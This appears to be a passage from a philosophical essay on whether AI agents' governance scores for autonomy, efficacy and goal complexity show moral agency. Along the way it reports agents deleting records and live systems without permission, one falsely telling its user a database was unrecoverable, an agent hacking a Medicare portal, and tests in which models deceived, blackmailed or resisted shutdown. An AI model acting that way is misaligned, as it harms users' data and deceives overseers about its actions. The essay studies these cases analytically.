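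Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on each project, and so handles the same command differently a week later. To a user who sees only commands and results, its rules have changed, so it is adaptable. To an engineer who can see everything, the notes are more input to a program whose rules haven't changed. The system may therefore be an agent at the user's level of abstraction but not at the engineer's. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and say moral agenthood also depends on the level of abstraction.

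Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as one that can perform actions for good or evil. In *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi puts this in terms of good or evil impact. Morality is treated as a threshold on the features under observation. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For a coding agent, the feature might be the number of customer records it deletes without permission, and the threshold might be zero. Deleting one record without permission would then make the agent evil under this definition, even if it had no free will or mental states and was not responsible for what it did.

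*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* criticises both the use of the three criteria and the underlying idea, roughly that a moral agent is a system viewed at a particular level of abstraction. The second criticism seems right, because whether someone is a moral agent should depend on what she is like, not on which of her features an onlooker chooses to consider. The threshold also comes from outside the agent. An agent may have no means of recognising it, so an agent that crosses it need not have ignored any moral reason.

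Floridi and Sanders count animals as moral agents. On their definition, a lion is evil if the threshold rules out killing gazelles, and few people will accept that. Brey (2014) has a better term for such cases, "moral factors", meaning the parts of a network that have moral implications. He studies artifacts as moral factors instead of attributing moral agency to them. Claude Code was a moral factor in the loss of the records.

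If the colleague adopted Floridi and Sanders' definition, he could call Claude Code a moral agent, but he would no longer mean that it had failed to meet an obligation. He also wouldn't need the high scores, because at a given level of abstraction a system either meets their three criteria or doesn't.

### Moor's types and the Responsibility Index

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, observes that several writers take the "agent" in "artificial moral agent" from software engineering, and that questions of responsibility and rights don't arise in that usage. It then describes four types of machine agent that the philosopher James Moor distinguished in 2006. An ethical impact agent, such as a robot jockey, has morally important effects. An implicit ethical agent, such as a safe autopilot, has safeguards in its design. An explicit ethical agent does some kind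 of moral calculation, for example by using formal methods to estimate utility. A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and can usually justify them. Moor had normal adult humans in mind for the last type and accepted that no existing machine belonged to it.

The Responsibility Index, a 2025 proposal for regulators, combines Moor's types with the factors of complexity, autonomy and predictability. Of the governance taxonomies, it comes closest to doubling as a scale of moral agency, but its purpose is to determine people's duties. The index links complexity to duties under the EU's AI Act to manage systemic risk, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to keeping the system interpretable and traceable. It doesn't yet have settled thresholds for autonomy or unpredictability.

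The case for the index does include a step from autonomy to moral agency. A cash machine that refuses to pay out more than the account holds is an implicit ethical agent. The argument is that its designers have transferred some of their authority over norms to the machine, and that because it enforces the limit without further human intervention, we are justified in speaking of moral agency even if it understands nothing. But a turnstile also keeps out people who haven't paid, without an attendant, and it is no more a moral agent than a locked door is, since it was the transport company that decided passengers owe a fare.

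Predictability is an odd dimension for a scale of moral agency. Regulators have good reason to watch a system more closely when they can't predict it. But an honest person who finds a wallet is a moral agent, even though their behavior is much easier to predict than a coin toss.

### Acting for reasons

Dung's account is more promising for the colleague because one of its five dimensions of agency, intentionality, resembles a condition for moral agency. Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons. Dung adds it to the account himself, but takes efficacy and planning from Chan and colleagues, who call efficacy "directness of impact".

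| Dimension | What a minimal degree takes | What a high degree takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Attributing goals to the system helps predict its behaviour, as with bacteria | It chooses actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | It can start acting without anyone activating it | It relies more on learning and less on what its designer built in |
| Efficacy | It acts on a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises | It achieves its goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring |
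| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth having as a means to others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Left open | It has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

The colleague's argument would be stronger if planning well were enough for acting for reasons. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues for something like this about model-based reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards and represent what their actions will lead to. He argues that such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. Dung replies that this is only what he already counts as a high degree of goal-directedness. He thinks a reason is the system's own only if the system has beliefs that it can combine and adjust to new evidence. The system may also need to be able to recognise its reasons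 as reasons and reject the bad ones. He considers it conceivable that some present or near-future systems have such beliefs.

According to Dung, all the other dimensions of agency presuppose some goal-directedness but are otherwise conceptually independent. If so, a system could in principle score high on autonomy, efficacy and planning and low on intentionality. None of the three governance taxonomies has a dimension for intentionality, so even the highest scores on them would not guarantee that a system acts for reasons. That counts against the idea that the scores constitute moral agency. The scores could still correlate with moral agency, since Dung expects planning ability to go with general intelligence, and acting for reasons might do so as well.

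Dung explicitly sets moral agency aside, since agency in general does not require it. A system could therefore score highest on all five of his dimensions without being a moral agent. For example, an investment program could have beliefs about markets, reflect on its reasons for every trade and reject the weak ones, but never consider anything except profit.

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) uses both Dung's profile and Floridi and Sanders' criteria to explain what agency means for networks of medical AI agents. Its moral question is how such networks might change patients' and doctors' values and expectations.

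### Functional free will

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, argues that some AI agents already have free will. His 2025 paper, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, gives three conditions for free will. The system must act on goals (intentional agency), have genuine alternatives, and be able to control its actions.

Martela builds on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List. Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Martela says a system has "functional free will" if we cannot understand and predict its behaviour without supposing that it meets the three conditions. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List likewise concludes that a system that passes his test has free will in a pragmatic, diagnostically useful sense.

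Martela considers two cases: Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictitious assassin drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that the only viable way to explain what either does is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He doesn't conclude that they are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

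The colleague could use this to connect high scores with intentional action, which a minimal moral agent must be capable of. Martela is interested in agents that create goals for themselves, break them into plans and adjust their tactics. An agent that does this well also scores high for goal complexity. If we can explain its behaviour only by attributing intentions to it, we have a reason to think it acts intentionally.

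Critics can object that a useful way of predicting a system might not describe anything inside it. For example, people find it useful to say that a chess program wants to capture the queen. On the standard theory of action, an intention has to cause the behaviour, so being useful for prediction isn't enough. Martela has the fair reply that we mostly know about other people's intentions in the same way, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise.

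Even if Martela is right about intentions, his cases suggest that functional free will has little to do with morality. He attributes it to both Voyager, which plays a game, and Spitenik, which kills people, for the same reasons. Neither has to know that killing is worse than digging up blocks. Martela accepts that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and he says that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it. The summary in Neuroscience News nevertheless suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. That doesn't follow for a drone that has free will in Martela's sense but no moral compass, because it still lacks something that a responsible agent needs.

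### How much agency and what kind

Fourie makes the most direct objection to the argument. He argues that an agentic profile describes how much agency a system has and in what combination, but not what type of agency it is. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. Moral agency concerns an agent's inner motivation, above all its intentions. Fourie combines this distinction with two others, individual or collective and human or non-human, to give eight types.

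| Who or what acts | Moral agency | Legal agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual human | Conventional: an adult | Conventional: a legally competent adult |
| Human collective | Contested: a nation responsible for atrocities | Contested: a group liable for reparations |
| Individual non-human | Controversial: an AI system as a moral agent | Controversial: an animal, or perhaps an AI system |
| Non-human collective | Contested: a corporation with moral obligations | Conventional: a corporation |

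Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent. He is more open to legal agency for very capable systems when nobody can trace the system's actions to a particular human decision. Legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers and owners without replacing it. The typology has no category for an agent that is neither moral nor legal, which is how most people would classify Claude Code.

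Fourie's objection is clearly correct for legal agency. A business can sign contracts in its own name once the law recognises it as a company, even if its staff, plans and budget have not changed, so a profile of its abilities would not show whether it has legal agency.

Moral agency is less straightforward, because a child becomes a moral agent by developing certain abilities, not by being registered as one. Someone who thinks moral agency is just agency of a sufficient degree will say that her profile, if complete enough, does settle whether she is a moral agent. Fourie's only reason for doubting that an AI system qualifies is that the threshold for moral agency is particularly high, and the colleague can reply that some systems have reached it.

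A better objection would describe two agents with the same scores, only one of which is a moral agent. Suppose two bookkeeping agents score the same on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, and each finds that a customer has overpaid. One refunds the money because keeping it would be dishonest. The other refunds it because refunds lead to better reviews, and would keep the money if the customer were never going to notice. Only the first acts on a moral reason. If such a pair is possible, the four scores don't constitute moral agency, and the colleague has to show that they are at least good evidence of it.

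## How the purpose of risk assessment selects the dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their four scales to help regulators match safeguards to the dangers of different AI agents. Scales built for this purpose may measure the features that make a system dangerous and leave out those that would make it a moral agent. A reader needs to know how much they leave out before treating a high score as evidence of moral agency.

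Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took their dimensions from computer scientists' definitions of an agent, so danger was not the only influence on their choice. They have no scale for reflection, although one of the definitions describes agents that reflect on past days while planning the next, and reflection seems relevant to moral agency. They do have a scale for generality, and they explain its importance by pointing to debates about how general-purpose technologies change the economy.

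### A regulatory use for each dimension

Some regulators set safeguards in proportion to risk, as the EU does in its AI Act. Others write rules for a particular sector, such as driverless cars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think both approaches would work better if regulators knew more about an agent's properties, and they describe a use for each dimension.

| Dimension | What it helps regulators decide | Safeguards at the low end | Safeguards at the high end |
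| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | How strong oversight should be | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent |
| Efficacy | How much risk the agent poses | Basic controls for an agent confined to a simulation | Impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures for an agent that acts in the physical world |
| Goal complexity | How to check the agent's alignment | Simple tests of whether outputs match instructions | Advanced oversight methods and study of the model's internal workings |
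| Generality | How widely the rules should apply | Rules for one domain | Rules that span several domains |

Checking alignment means checking that a system pursues the goals people intended. This is fairly easy for an agent that summarises documents, because people can compare its summaries with ones that humans wrote. It is much harder for an agent that balances many goals over a long period, because people may not be able to tell whether it made the right trade-offs. Regulators can therefore treat a high score for goal complexity as a warning that bad goals would be hard to detect, and even a system with terrible goals can score highly.

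The influence of risk assessment is clearest in the efficacy dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel weight an agent's impact by how much its environment matters to human life and well-being. They add that efficacy rises dramatically when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users. This makes sense for assessing risk, because the same mistake will reach more people. But reach has no bearing on moral agency, since a shopkeeper who opens a second branch is no more a moral agent than before.

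### Other purposes and other dimensions

Researchers with other aims have chosen different features, or graded the same feature differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the source of the AI Agent Index's ratings, is meant to help developers decide how much to involve the user. The paper separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. By this definition, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do so little. But it has high autonomy if it works through many calculations in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

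The essay also proposes that an outside body, such as a government agency, test agents and issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. An agent certified for L2 would work closely with its user, even if the underlying model could do the whole job alone. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the second agent as much safer, even though the two are about equally risky because they differ by only one click.

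Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to be able to limit agency directly. They worry about tests in which language models have deceived people, resorted to blackmail or resisted shutdown. They grade three features:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding, whatever the task in front of it requires.
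- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first approaches fail.

Boddy and Joseph say they picked the features that appear most often in writing about agency, in fields from biology to law. But the three features also closely match their worry, because a system with rigid preferences and persistent goals would be hard to correct.

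Boddy and Joseph propose to measure each feature inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the network's internal activations. A second probe supplies a direction *v* in activation space. The system replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, adjusting α until the first probe's output reaches a target between −1 and 1. An operator could set the targets with sliders. For an agent that helps run critical infrastructure, they suggest low preference rigidity, low independence and high goal persistence. They haven't tested the method on these features and accept that it needs empirical validation.

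A high score for goal persistence can count against moral agency. Suppose an agent arranging a factory's waste disposal drops its plan when it learns that the waste would poison a village. It would probably score lower than an agent that found a way around the villagers' objections, but only the first agent seems to have responded to a moral reason.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer, rather than the person in the driver's seat, is criminally liable for how the car drives itself. On the same principle that liability follows control, the classification grades an agent by whether the user or the system decides when and how to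 act, how general its functions are, and which outside tools it can reach.

Soder and colleagues hold the user mostly liable at the lowest levels of autonomy and shift liability towards the developer as autonomy rises. They are inconsistent about where the shift begins. Their summary puts it at level 3, but their main text leaves users in charge, and so liable, up to level 3. They want both sides to keep some liability, because users who expected none might deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly. The AI system itself is not liable at any level.

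The colleague treats Claude Code's autonomy as a reason to blame Claude Code, but Soder et al. would treat it as a reason to shift some of the cost of the lost records from the programmer to Anthropic. The programmer would still bear part of that cost for choosing to turn on auto-approve and go to bed.

Scientists who want to compare their results need different dimensions. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that two papers at the same conference used "agent" for things as different as a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions and simulated players that learn games such as hide-and-seek. Bent wants a vocabulary that covers both, with grades for learning and for consistency over time. Bent also reports that a nonprofit advocacy group grades "agentiality", the degree to which a system is authorised to represent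 its user. A shopping assistant that works for the shop would score low, however capable it was.

Nearly all these schemes include some version of independence from human supervision. Regulators, courts and developers each have a practical reason to include it, because they all need to know whether anybody can stop the system. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that independence matters for agency in general, and even weaker evidence that it matters for moral agency.

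### Disclaimers about moral agency

Chan and colleagues say explicitly that their paper is not about the moral agency or consciousness of machines. They use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, which they think overlooks how machine learning systems can produce outcomes that nobody foresaw, even without a bug. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from humans to the system.

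It may seem hard to hold both positions, since we usually blame people less for what they can't control. Chan and colleagues answer with the example of negligent hiring. An employer who hires carelessly can be liable when an employee causes harm, even without directing the employee's every move. The example shows that people can be responsible for agents they only partly control. But it doesn't help show that AI systems are not moral agents, because the employee is a moral agent, and if he robs a customer, he and his employer may both have done wrong.

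Bent deals with the problem by replacing "agency" with "agenticness", the degree to which a system has agent-like features. In philosophy and sociology, "agency" means roughly the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework, and Bent makes no claim about whether a system has that capacity. If the AI Agent Index had rated Claude Code's "agenticness", the colleague might have been slower to call it a wrongdoer.

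Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that loose use of the word "autonomous" does real damage. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, whereas Kant used the word for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. People who mix up the two may explain an accident by the system's "autonomous behaviour" and stop asking who gave it permission to do so much. Medsker and Virmani call the confusion a category mistake, like asking whether one number is heavier than another. That goes too far, because a machine that acts on moral principles is a coherent idea, unlike a heavy number, even if no machine so far has done so.

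People who assess the risks of AI agents find it hard to keep moral language out of their descriptions. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a database that its user had told it not to touch, then falsely told him that he couldn't restore it. Medsker and Virmani write that the agent lied, but lying normally requires an intention to deceive, not just a false output.

Two cases give mixed support to the fear that talk of autonomy lets people escape responsibility. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer had followed a chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him C$812. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed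 the outage to user error because an engineer had overly broad permissions, so it blamed a human, though possibly the wrong one. Ordinary people don't seem especially inclined to blame the machine either. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers responsible.

### The Medicare breach

A recent breach in Australia shows whom a government holds to account when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance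 scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it sent an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there took almost 36 hours to notice the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything.

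Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the late disclosure with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. These include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

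The prime minister's press release described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites, but none of these measures would punish the agent. The government could talk about the system as an agent and still hold its makers accountable, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

The response is much weaker evidence about whether the agent was a moral agent. A government has practical reasons to pursue OpenAI whether or not it was, since it can fine a company, question its executives and make it report sooner next time. A company can already commit a "failure to prevent" offence by not stopping its staff from paying bribes, even though the staff are moral agents and prosecutors can charge them too.

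For the same reason, the programmer and Anthropic would still be responsible if the colleague turned out to be right about Claude Code. One party's blame need not shrink because another has also done wrong. Companies may still find it convenient to pretend otherwise, and they could cite a published autonomy score in support. That risk is a reason to demand good evidence before we call a system a moral agent, but it isn't evidence that the system is not one.

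### Construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) is the classic account of what counts as good evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. Nobody can observe a quality such as anxiety directly, and there is no perfect measure to check a test against, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking the scores against a theory. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people do worse under pressure and become less anxious after successful treatment. If the scores behave as the theory predicts, we have some reason to think the test measures anxiety. If they don't, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

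Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that researchers validate an inference from test scores, not the test itself, so the same scores can support one inference but not another. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs reasonably well. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The scores were therefore a poor guide to who needed help. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many harms caused by algorithms come from such mismatches between the quality people care about and what a system measures.

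Nobody has yet validated the governance scores even as measures of risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating a metric for each dimension remains a significant task. One could start by checking whether agents with higher efficacy scores cause more serious accidents. Soder and colleagues say that realistic tests of autonomy are an open research problem.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test of autonomy that illustrates the difficulty. An agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as L5. If not, testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. But autonomy in the essay's sense is supposed to be independent of capability, and this test partly measures skill. Two agents with the same design could get different levels because one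 is better at the tasks, and a single agent could drop a level because the testers chose harder ones.

To validate the scores as evidence of moral agency, the colleague would need predictions from a theory of moral agency. Semler's account predicts, for example, that a system with moral concepts can tell moral rules from mere conventions, so the colleague could test whether systems with higher scores do this more reliably. He would also have to check that the scores don't rise for irrelevant reasons. The efficacy score fails this check at least in part, because it rises with the number of users.

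Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. On this view, if companies used autonomy scores to excuse themselves, that would count against the validity of reading the scores as signs of moral agency. Courts would have reason to avoid such a reading. But whether Claude Code is a moral agent can't depend on how Anthropic would use that finding in its legal defense, so it seems better to separate the question of whether the reading is accurate from the question of what its consequences would be.

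### Purpose and evidence

The colleague can fairly reply to much of this that a tool's purpose doesn't limit what it can be evidence of. Officers on eighteenth-century ships recorded the wind several times a day to help them navigate, and climate scientists now use their logbooks to reconstruct the weather of the period. Chan and colleagues say that their paper is not about moral agency, which limits what they are claiming, but their four characteristics could still be signs of it. Dismissing the colleague's inference merely because the scales came from risk assessment would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin.

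However, the climate scientists had to translate the logbooks' descriptions of wind strength into a common scale before using them, because sailors of different nations used their own terms. They also compared the entries of ships that had sailed together to see whether the officers agreed. The colleague has done nothing comparable with the AI Agent Index.

Researchers chose the dimensions largely for reasons other than distinguishing moral agents, so any link between a high score and moral agency depends on what each dimension measures. Some dimensions may well have such a link, because some abilities that make a system more dangerous are also useful to a moral agent. Planning ahead helps a poisoner, but it also helps someone keep a promise she made a year ago. Having a hundred million users makes a system more dangerous without helping it act as a moral agent. Inferring moral agency from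 a high score could therefore be reasonable for one dimension and unfounded for another.

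## Autonomy, efficacy and directness of impact as evidence of moral agency

People can change an AI agent's autonomy, efficacy and directness of impact without changing the underlying model, for example by switching on auto-approve or adding a tool. To decide whether an agent's scores on these properties are evidence of moral agency, we can ask whether a moral agent has to score high, whether scoring high is enough to make something a moral agent, and whether a higher score means more moral agency. Semler thinks a being either can act wrongly or can't, so on her view the last question is whether a higher score makes it more likely that a system can act wrongly at all.

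### The permission case

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet an efficacy grade of E.3 when it has tools. It mostly affects the world through people who read its answers, but it can also operate a computer directly, for example by controlling a web browser. Suppose a shop uses it to handle refunds, and an administrator then removes its tools, so that it can only chat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't grade that version, but they give E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools, and their efficacy matrix gives the same grade to any system that has a minor impact through human intermediaries. The refund agent's grade would therefore drop from E.3 to E.2, even though the model hasn't changed.

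It's hard to believe that Claude's moral agency fell too when it lost its tools. Losing them didn't change whether it could recognise that keeping a customer's money was dishonest. The argument doesn't assume that Claude is a moral agent, only that it kept whatever moral agency it had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what an agent is like internally, from wide abilities, which also depend on the agent's surroundings. The ability to issue refunds is wide because it requires access to the shop's payment system. Recognising dishonesty and deciding against it look like narrow abilities, so two copies of the model would share them even if only one copy had tools.

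Someone could object that the agent is the whole system, including the tools, so the administrator has replaced one agent with another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, and leave the question open. But counting two agents doesn't help the colleague's case much. The only difference between them is that one can take certain actions the other can't, which is a poor reason to call it more of a moral agent.

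The objection does show that the permission case works only for tools that carry out decisions the model has already made, because some tools help an agent think. Suppose the refund agent records its promises to customers in a file. Without the file it can't take an earlier promise into account, so it may well become less responsive to moral reasons, as a man with severe amnesia might if he lost his diary.

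### Locked-in syndrome and the supervised trainee

Dung grades efficacy by how much a system depends on someone else to affect the world. He doesn't rate paraplegic people lower, since they have many other ways of doing things. But he thinks people with locked-in syndrome lack efficacy, although he rates them high on every other dimension of agency.

Suppose a woman who can move only her eyes sees a nurse steal another patient's ring. When the police read out a list of names, she blinks at the name of a different nurse, whom she dislikes. She has done something seriously wrong, so a moral agent doesn't need high efficacy.

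Moral agency may not require any efficacy, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something unable to influence its environment is not an agent at all. If a woman with locked-in syndrome told a lie using eye movements and then lost those too, she would still be a moral agent. She could regret the lie and resolve to correct it if she ever got the chance. Dung's account is compatible with this, because he says only that locked-in syndrome diminishes a person's agency, and he treats moral agency as a separate matter.

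Low autonomy is also compatible with moral agency. A trainee pharmacist may not hand over a bottle until her supervisor has checked it. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale she would be at about A.2, where the principal stays engaged and ready to take over. If she realises she has put the wrong pills in a bottle and keeps quiet to avoid embarrassment, she has done wrong, even if the supervisor catches the mistake.

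When she qualifies, her supervisor stops checking her work because she has learned enough about drugs, and her grade rises to about A.4. She now has more to answer for, because nobody else will catch her mistakes, but she is no more of a moral agent than she was the day before. An equally honest trainee who failed the exam would stay at A.2.

### High scores without moral agency

An automatic floodgate opens whenever the river behind it reaches a certain height, releasing an enormous amount of water without anyone's approval. Within its one job, it would score about A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy, and its impact is as direct as possible because no human acts between its sensor and its gate. But if the water drowned a family camping downstream, the floodgate would not have done anything wrong.

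A floodgate would score near the bottom for goal complexity and generality, so the colleague may object that it is too simple to be a fair test. But if those low scores rule it out as a moral agent, then high scores for autonomy, efficacy and directness of impact are not enough to establish moral agency.

He could still claim that autonomy and efficacy count in combination with other features, but moral agency doesn't require much of either. The woman with locked-in syndrome is a moral agent with almost no efficacy, and the trainee is one with little autonomy.

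### Capacity and opportunity

A better reply is that these dimensions measure the opportunity to exercise moral agency, not whether a system has it. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) explain that someone responsible for wrongdoing needs both normative competence, the ability to recognise what is wrong and act accordingly, and situational control, circumstances that gave her a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

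Semler's coerced dog thief has the competence but lacks the opportunity. The coercion may excuse his theft, but he is still a responsible agent when he commits it. Brink and Nelkin add that responsibility depends on having the relevant capacities, not on using them. If it depended on using them, we couldn't blame anyone who knowingly does wrong.

The same distinction applies to abilities of any kind. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. Kittle writes in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that having a general ability doesn't entail having an opportunity to use it. Likewise, the refund agent kept its general ability to issue refunds when the administrator withdrew its tools, but lost the opportunity to use it.

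If we had already shown that a system was competent, its autonomy and efficacy could help us decide whether to blame it for a particular act. We couldn't fairly blame it for failing to stop a process it had no means of stopping. But the scores are a rough guide even to an agent's opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. The trainee pharmacist has little autonomy but an excellent opportunity to avoid wrongdoing, because the person standing next to her can answer her questions. Claude Code had the most autonomy while the programmer was asleep, when it had nobody to ask about the customer's records, though it could have stopped and waited.

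Brink and Nelkin allow that competence and opportunity may interact, so that a very good opportunity might make up for somewhat weak competence. But they treat both as necessary, so opportunity can't make up for a complete lack of competence. For example, a toddler alone in a kitchen with matches has ample opportunity to burn the house down, but he isn't responsible if he does.

The colleague could also argue that responsibility requires some control over what happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, one standard idea is that responsible agents have a kind of control that lets them act differently than they do. If a being's choices never made a difference to anything, it would be hard to say what it was responsible for.

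This is plausible, but it only sets a minimum. Efficacy grades rise as an agent's effects become larger and harder to undo, whereas responsibility depends on control over one's own choices. Someone who poisons a meal that the intended victim never eats is still responsible for the attempt. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought it paradoxical that we hold people responsible for things that depend partly on luck. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* answers that responsibility never required total control, only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Even a huge increase in efficacy might not change that ability.

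### Freedom from supervision and self-government

The inference from autonomy to moral agency looks stronger than it is because "autonomy" has two meanings. On the governance scales it means freedom from supervision, but in moral philosophy it usually means governing oneself by one's own values. A nun who has vowed obedience can be autonomous in the philosophers' sense even though her abbess decides how she spends each hour, because she chose the vow and would choose it again. An addict who lives alone is unsupervised, but he may lack this kind of autonomy because he keeps doing what he wishes he didn't. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends calling machines "independent" instead, because people tend to believe that something described as autonomous can act morally and take responsibility.

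An agent can be free of all supervision without governing itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when no principal retains authority over it, wherever its goals came from. Suppose a company builds an agent to sell fake concert tickets, then goes bankrupt and dissolves, and nobody inherits control of the agent. The agent is then autonomous by this definition, even though it has never examined its goal and may be unable to.

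*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes the autonomy that matters for capabilities from moral autonomy. The first requires intelligence, ways of influencing the environment and stable goals. Moral autonomy also requires the ability to take responsibility for one's actions, which may require sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong. The paper argues that systems with only the first kind are more dangerous because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour by themselves. If so, people should supervise an agent more closely when it has a high autonomy score and no moral agency, and they should not treat the score as a sign that the agent can take responsibility.

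Self-government may also depend on an agent's history. Hakli and Mäkela argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency usually requires would lack the autonomy needed for responsibility, because engineers produced it. This seems too strong as it stands, since parents and teachers also shape children's values before the children can object. The argument needs a further difference between raising a child and engineering a robot. But if the argument is right, a robot could work for years without supervision and still lack the autonomy that responsibility requires.

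### Directness of impact and blame

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that carries them out. Suppose each makes a disastrous choice once in every 100 trades, and a human broker reviews the first adviser's recommendations and catches nine out of ten disastrous ones. The adviser that acts directly causes a disaster once in every 100 trades, and the one that only recommends trades causes one in every 1,000. An investor should care a great deal about this difference, but it comes entirely from the broker, since the two systems choose equally badly.

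Directness also affects who else could have prevented the harm. If a system recommends a trade that ruins a client, the broker who made the trade shares the blame because he could have refused. If the system made the trade itself, investigators have to consider who gave it access to the client's money. In either case, how directly the system caused the harm doesn't show whether it understood that gambling with someone's savings was wrong.

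The same is true of people. Brink and Nelkin discuss the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. His impact is direct, and he will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't, but he isn't guilty. A crime boss who orders a murder acts only through other people, any of whom could refuse, yet he is at least as guilty as the gunman.

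Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether a wrongdoer knew the act was wrong. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that Brink's theory fails to account for the importance of ignorance that an act is wrong. If Husak is right, we need to know even more about the actor's state of mind, which a directness score does not measure.

Ordinary people don't seem to blame an AI system merely because it performs the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports an experiment with three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. The AI does the hacking in all three, so its impact is equally direct. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the AI and its user each deserved.

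| Version of the story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
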